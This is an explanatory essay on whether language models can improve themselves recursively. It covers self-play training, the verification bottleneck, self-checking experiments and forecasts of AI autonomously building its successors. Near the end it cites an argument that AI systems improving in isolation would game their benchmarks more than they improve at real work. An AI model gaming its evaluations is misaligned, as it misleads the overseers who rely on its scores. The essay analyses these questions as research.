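If the finding is general, it weakens the bootstrapping idea more than it may appear to. The proposer in Absolute Zero gets no reward for a task that the solver never solves, so each round rewards practice on tasks the model can already solve at least some of the time. For the system to become arbitrarily intelligent, practice on those tasks would have to keep making it able to solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

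The replies on LessWrong did not settle the matter. One pointed out that pass@k can't distinguish training that teaches nothing new from training that teaches new things while making the answers less varied. Another cited ProRL, an NVIDIA study of prolonged reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. According to *ProRL Summary*, the study argues that earlier studies relied on domains where the models were already overtrained and stopped reinforcement learning too early.

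A commenter who had read the NVIDIA paper was unconvinced, for three reasons. The starting model had already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it was a poor stand-in for a base model. The main chart used only 16 tries, which may be too few for a base model to catch up. With a very large number of tries, the final version mostly looked worse than an intermediate one. The commenter accepted that reinforcement learning can teach a model entirely new things on simple enough problems, but doubted that current methods do so on interesting ones.

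Sholto Douglas's remark about Go and chess programs, which Lambert quoted, was a reply to the same study, made later that month to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI*. Douglas also suspected that the study had used far less computing power for reinforcement learning than had gone into the base models. But Douglas noted that a game of Go always provides a reward to learn from, because one player always wins, whereas a language model has to succeed at its task sometimes to get one.

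Yue and colleagues also contrast language models with Go programs, which could learn from scratch. They argue that a language model chooses among vastly more possible outputs and needs its pretraining to earn any reward at all, but that the same pretraining then keeps it close to what it already does. They limit their conclusion to current methods in the open-source community, and list larger-scale training and better exploration among the ways to overcome this limitation.

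### Evidence from 2026 on new ability

Later experiments have weakened the claim that reinforcement learning never enables a model to solve problems its base model can't. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that a base model had failed in all 256 tries. A non-trivial fraction became solvable during ordinary training with true rewards, including some from a benchmark outside the training data. As training continued, the model lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains, so a total pass@256 score would hide the gains.

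A model can fail a problem 256 times and still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in 500 tries on average, it will fail 256 in a row about 60% of the time, so some of these problems were probably solvable from the start.

The losses look real too. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests a method that protects rare correct answers during training. Most of the method's advantage came from keeping problems that the base model could already solve, though the evidence covers only one model family and two mathematics benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the difficulty of gains at the edge of a model's ability to a lack of correct samples to reinforce, the same obstacle that Roy and colleagues' 0.5B model met. Its proposed remedy is a curriculum, which Absolute Zero's proposer is supposed to provide.

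Sharpening might produce new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) starts from the fact that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will complete the chain about once in 1,250 tries. If practice on easier problems raises that rate to 95%, it will complete the chain about 36% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve, and train on, a problem it almost never solved before. This seems the most plausible way for practice on problems a model can already solve to help it solve harder ones, and it makes the line between elicitation and new ability much less sharp than the 2025 debate assumed.

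Studies of the models' internals give mixed evidence. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clearly present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines how models represent arithmetic errors and concludes that training changes the final output distribution but not those representations. Both papers could be right, since they measure different things.

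### Whether later self-play keeps improving

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies the same recipe to optimization problems, with optimization software as the external checker. Its 8-billion-parameter model, OPT-Zero, outperforms much larger general-purpose models on optimization benchmarks, including the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5. As in Absolute Zero, learning to pose problems mattered less than learning to solve them. The average score was 75.1 without training in posing problems and 69.1 without training in solving them. Self-play may stop producing gains even if it sometimes extends a model's abilities, and this result, though strong for a specialist model, doesn't show that the gains continue from round to round.

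Gains from the loop have levelled off where researchers have followed it for longer. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents, which are models that look things up before answering, by improving a proposer and a solver in turns. The 3B and 7B models both gained substantially in the first round. In the second, the 3B model improved by a further 2.2%, while the 7B model's score fell from 0.372 to 0.360. This doesn't fit well with the hope that larger models keep improving for longer.

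Pu and colleagues explain most clearly why this happens. With a strict filter and true rewards, their model learned quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was still contributing new problems. It learned more slowly until about step 440 by reusing old ones, and then stagnated. Late in a strictly filtered run with agreement rewards, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the task pool. Loosening the filter did not help, because the proposer was producing too few problems at the right difficulty for the solver. Their proposer also earned its highest reward for tasks the solver never solved, whereas Absolute Zero gives no reward for such tasks, so their proposer may have run out of usable tasks sooner than Absolute Zero's would.

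An executor can therefore check the answers in self-play, but it doesn't supply new material for tasks. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time. *SPICE* (2025) builds outside material into the method. The model writes questions while looking at a web document, then answers them without seeing it, so the questions can draw on information that the answering role doesn't have. The documents are meant to provide the external signal that sustained improvement needs. A large corpus would take much longer to exhaust than one model's ideas for Python programs, but it brings back the human-written data that Absolute Zero set out to avoid.

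## The verification bottleneck in arguments about recursive self-improvement

In Absolute Zero, Python decides whether an answer is right. Most work has no equivalent, since no interpreter can run a research proposal and report that it is a good one. This is a problem for premise 4, the claim that self-improvement will carry over from mathematics to AI research and other work. The objection, known as the verification bottleneck, goes like this:

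1. Training improves a model only if better outputs tend to earn higher rewards.
2. A reward computed from the model's own outputs depends on what the model already knows, so it fails where the model is ignorant or mistaken.
3. External checkers don't share the model's mistakes, but they exist for only some tasks.
4. On all other tasks, self-improvement stalls.

### The generation–verification gap

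A model's own signal can be better than this argument suggests, because a model can often recognize a good answer that it can't reliably produce. Few people can factor 8,051 in their heads, but most can check that it equals 83 times 97. This difference is called the generation–verification gap, a concept that *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) credits to Song and colleagues. One way to measure it is to let a model pick the best of several of its own answers. If its single answers are right 40% of the time and its picks 55%, the gap is 15 percentage points, and training on the picks should improve the single answers.

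The gap between generating and verifying answers has different causes in different tasks. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call the gap computational when checking an answer is easier than finding it, as with factoring. They call it factual when a model recognizes a fact it can't recall, and aesthetic when the model can tell good writing from bad but can't write well.

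Researchers studied the factual gap by training models on invented facts. The models learned to verify a fact before they could state it, and the gap tended to close with more training. A factual gap can therefore drive improvement only until the model can state what it already recognizes. When the researchers changed the answer to a fact in the training data, the models stated the new answer but still accepted the old one too. A model that grades its own answers could therefore reward outdated ones.

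### Where a reward can come from

The possible signals differ in how independent they are of the model, and also in what they measure.

| Signal | What decides success | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The rules of a formal logic | Somebody has to state the problem formally |
| Code executor | What a program does when it runs | Tests can miss errors |
| Real-world outcomes | Experiments, customers, users | Slow, expensive and noisy |
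| Unlabelled text | What the writer wrote next | The writer may be wrong, and describing a task isn't doing it |
| The model's judgement of its own work | The model | Its mistakes end up in the reward |

He et al. favour external signals because they stay reliable as the model changes. A compiler checks complex programs as reliably as simple ones, whereas a model's confidence shifts with every round of training. They include unlabelled text among these signals because it is plentiful and can supply rewards without human labels, for instance by rewarding a model for predicting the next token correctly.

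Like self-play in chess programs, these signals don't require a person in the loop. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) describe open-ended work as the hard case for recursive self-improvement, where the system has to improve its standard of success as well as its performance.

### Models that check their own work

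He et al. tested self-checking on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25 + 7 × 3 uses 3, 7 and 25 to reach 46. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. After each attempt, they prompted the model to act as a strict verifier, check that the expression used every number exactly once, work out its value, and answer true or false. Both models became more accurate on new puzzles than models rewarded for low entropy, a sign of high confidence.

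The model's own verdict almost certainly set the reward, and the ground-truth scoring function, a short program that evaluates the expression, was used to measure the results and train a comparison model. The paper is ambiguous on this point, since its mention of the program could mean that the program graded the answers during training. But it also calls the self-verification score the "proxy reward used during training" and tracks how often the proxy agreed with the true reward. Agreement dropped around step 200 and later settled above 50%, whereas it would have been 100% throughout if the program had set the reward.

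He et al. class self-verification as an external reward because it relies on tasks being easier to check than to solve. That classification is disputable, because their case for external rewards is that a compiler or proof checker is independent of the model. In self-verification the model is the checker, so training changes the solver and the checker together. It seems more accurate to call self-verification an intrinsic reward, though a better one than confidence because the model does a new calculation that can contradict its first answer.

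The true reward kept rising during training, which is encouraging, but the checking wasn't very good. Agreement just above 50% is easy to reach, because even a model that approved all its answers would agree with the true reward whenever it was right. The 1.7B base model also learned with only one of the two verification prompts tested. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to over 80%.

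### What a true checker adds

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared self-checking to a perfect checker on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out from people's statements who always tells the truth and who always lies. The model judged each of its answers several times, and the training program kept the answers on which the model's verdicts were consistent enough. Training then made approved answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The models trained on puzzles with two or three people and were tested on puzzles with up to eight.

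| Training of Gemma 3 4B | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0 |
| One self-checked round | 40.7 |
| Two self-checked rounds | 43.3 |
| Three self-checked rounds | 44.1 |
| One round with the true checker | 46.6 |
| One self-checked round, then one with the true checker | 53.2 |
| Two self-checked rounds, then one with the true checker | 52.6 |

A single round with the true checker beat three rounds without it. After one self-checked round, a second added 2.6 points, while a round with the true checker added 12.5. The score of 44.1 after three self-checked rounds overstates how well self-checking works, because it is the best result from four settings for how consistent the model's verdicts had to be. With the other three settings, the third round lowered the score from the 43.3 the model had already reached.

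The order of the rounds mattered too. In another experiment, the second round used harder puzzles, with four or five people. When the model trained with self-checking first and the true checker second, it scored 53.3%, the same as with the true checker in both rounds. In the reverse order, it finished between 45.4% and 48.0%, close to the 46.6% it had scored after the first round. Self-checking prepared the model well for training on true rewards but added little after such training.

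The main evidence against the bottleneck comes from a larger model, Gemma 3 12B. In a variant of the method, the model revised the answers it had rejected, then trained on pairs of rejected and improved answers. Its score rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, nearly 90% of the gain from one round with the true checker, which brought it to 53.6%. The 4B model got about 70% of the gain from true checking and the 1B model got none, so larger models may need a true checker less, at least on puzzles like these.

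This may not extend far, because a proposed solution to a Knights and Knaves puzzle is easy to check against the statements. Qi and colleagues also trained the 4B model on a broader set of problems, including proofs and science questions with no automatic check. With simple self-checking, its score on MATH-500 rose by only 1.6 points. They suspect that the model couldn't tell plausible but flawed reasoning from correct reasoning, although the change of subject may also have contributed. On the puzzles, simple self-checking raised accuracy on a single try but barely changed pass@32, which again looks like sharpening.

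### Two models of a closed loop

Sun and colleagues put the gap into equations that predict a ceiling. Let Uₛ be the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers and Uᵥ its uncertainty about the answers it picks as best, so that lower values are better. The gap is G = Uₛ − Uᵥ, and it drives both kinds of improvement:

dUₛ/dt = −α(kG − b) and dUᵥ/dt = −β(kG − b), with α > β

Here t is training time, k and b describe how strongly the gap drives improvement, and α and β are the rates at which solving and verifying improve. Because solving improves faster, the gap shrinks and progress slows down exponentially. The solver ends up at

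Uₛ(∞) = Uₛ(0) − (α/(α − β)) · (G(0) − b/k)

Suppose b is zero, α is twice β, and the two uncertainties start at 1.0 and 0.8. Both then fall to 0.6 and stay there. A larger initial gap would allow more improvement, but the model can't widen the gap by itself.

Exponential curves fitted the results of ten rounds of self-improvement well. Sun and colleagues then tested whether outside data could raise the ceiling by adding answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. On the MATH training problems, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 52.5% with these answers and 49.2% without them, and adding them earlier or later in training made little difference. On the easier GSM8K problems, self-improvement alone raised Llama's score from 63.1% to 88.7%, close to DeepSeek-V3's 91.2%, and adding DeepSeek-V3's answers didn't help.

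The predicted ceiling depends on assuming that α is greater than β. If verification improved as fast as solving, the gap would stay open and these equations would have no ceiling, which is roughly premise 3. Sun and colleagues call their approach phenomenological, meaning it describes the curves without deriving them from how neural networks learn. Uncertainty is also a questionable measure of ability, because sharpening makes a model more certain of its wrong answers too. In these experiments, though, accuracy did rise as uncertainty fell.

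Zenil and colleagues simulated a closed loop without a language model. The learner had to identify a hidden program from a set of 11,250, each of which generates a sequence of zeros and ones. It started with eight bits of the hidden program's sequence and chose a program that fitted them. In each of 14 further rounds, it received one more bit, either from the program it had chosen or from the hidden one. The researchers repeated this for 48 hidden programs.

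| Source of each new bit | Accuracy on a 64-bit continuation | Programs identified exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own prediction | 0.538 | 2.1% |
| The hidden program, at a random position | 0.990 | 87.5% |
| The hidden program, where the learner was least certain | 1.000 | 100% |

Guessing would give about 0.5, so the closed loop learned almost nothing. In all three loops, the learner's program fit all the evidence it had accepted, so its consistency with that evidence did not reveal any errors.

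The setting is too simple to prove much about language models. Its "verifier" supplies the correct bit, whereas a proof checker only accepts or rejects what a model proposes. Singling out one of 11,250 programs takes about 13.5 bits of information, so it isn't surprising that 14 true bits on top of the first eight were usually enough. The learner also had no generation–verification gap to exploit, whereas such a gap is why self-checking helped in the Countdown and Knights and Knaves experiments.

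Their mathematics is more useful, because it shows that a loop can keep improving on a shrinking share of outside information. Suppose each round removes a fraction aₜ of the model's remaining error by mixing in outside data. After t rounds, the share of the original error that remains is

(1 − a₀)(1 − a₁) … (1 − aₜ₋₁)

If the outside contribution shrinks as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error still goes to zero. If it shrinks as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the error remains forever. In this idealized case, an AI system could do more and more of its learning from its own outputs, as long as the outside corrections didn't fade too quickly.

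### AI research as a special case

Recursive self-improvement could also come from methods other than training on a model's own votes. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives odds of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. He puts the odds at 30% by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark described a system that someone could tell to "make a better version of yourself" and then leave to do so on its own.

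Clark's evidence comes from AI agents that do research and engineering tasks, so it doesn't depend on the first three premises. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. The average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speedup. On PostTrainBench, where agents fine-tune small models, the best agents scored 25–28% in spring 2026, compared with 51% for versions that human researchers had trained.

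Both tasks have an external check, because anyone can time a training run or score a model on a benchmark. Clark acknowledges that kernels, the low-level code that runs operations on AI chips, are unusually easy to check when designing them. Clark also acknowledges that it isn't clear how much of AI research, as opposed to engineering, AI can automate. But Clark thinks the field advances mainly by scaling a system up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI research is much easier to check than most other work, and the bottleneck is a weaker objection to AI that builds AI than to premise 4 as a whole. Clark's company, Anthropic, is more guarded about the outcome. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems do a growing share of the company's AI development, but adds that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable".

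Lambert forecasts lossy self-improvement partly because of a version of the verification bottleneck. According to the Interconnects essay, agents can already lower a model's test loss (its average error in predicting text), but a lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model. The best researchers balance many measures at once, and Lambert thinks most of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance.

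Even with better checkers, other things would slow recursive self-improvement. Thousands of copies of similar models tend to try similar ideas, and they have to wait for experiments and human decisions. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If a tenth of a job can't be split up, no number of parallel workers can finish it more than ten times faster than one worker could. People also decide who gets computing power, and Lambert doubts that a company would give billions of dollars' worth of it to AI systems working alone.

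### A datacentre without feedback

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI research may become automated but denies that this would quickly produce superintelligence in other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects AI systems improving themselves in an isolated datacentre to get better at their benchmarks without improving as much at real work. Even in programming, Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test based on real software problems.

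The underlying claim is that models get good at what they practise, and that most work gives them nothing to practise on. The internet is full of finished code, but for negotiating a deal or running a company, it mostly has descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

Reed anticipates several replies:

- **Models could learn from less data.** This wouldn't help, Reed argues, if the relevant data doesn't exist at all.
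- **AI systems could simulate the missing experience.** They couldn't tell whether a simulation was accurate without the real thing to compare it with. Some information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until people in a market make their choices.
- **AI researchers could invent a method for learning on the job.** They would still need varied real problems to find out which method worked best.

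The reply about learning on the job seems the strongest of these. A method developed on code and simulated tasks could be useful without being perfect, and once deployed it could improve by working on real problems. Some evidence also suggests that practice transfers, since Absolute Zero's models practised only on code and got better at mathematics. However, code and mathematics are closely related, and transfer from programming to diplomacy would be much stronger evidence.

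Reed's argument does less to rule out AI that builds better AI. Reed names coding as an exception to the shortage of data and notes that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer. AI companies also sell their models, so they can still get the feedback that Reed considers essential. If Reed is right, recursive self-improvement could still happen in AI research, while progress in other fields would depend on how quickly companies deploy their models there.

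### Whether AI can judge research

AI agents can already do some research when they have a score to improve. Clark describes a small experiment at Anthropic on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people find hard to check. A researcher gave a team of agents a direction to explore, and the agents developed methods that beat a baseline designed at Anthropic. The result had not yet carried over to a production model.

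In that experiment a person still chose the direction. The AI researcher Herbie Bradley, quoted in The Decoder's report on Clark's essay, expects models to take over junior research work but not "research taste and creativity" or the planning of a long-term research agenda. The verification bottleneck is one reason such judgement might be hard to train. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing, so a model would get few rewards to learn from.

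Clark doesn't think weak research judgement would prevent recursive self-improvement. In May 2026 Clark's sense was that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, but that systems good at routine research could still improve themselves, though more slowly than if they had such ideas.

Poor judgement may also matter less in AI research than in many other fields, because an agent that can't tell which of two ideas is better can often test both. A company can try a hundred fine-tuning methods on small models and keep the best one. But training a hundred frontier models to compare their designs is too expensive, so the company still needs researchers, human or AI, who can predict which small-scale results will hold for frontier models.
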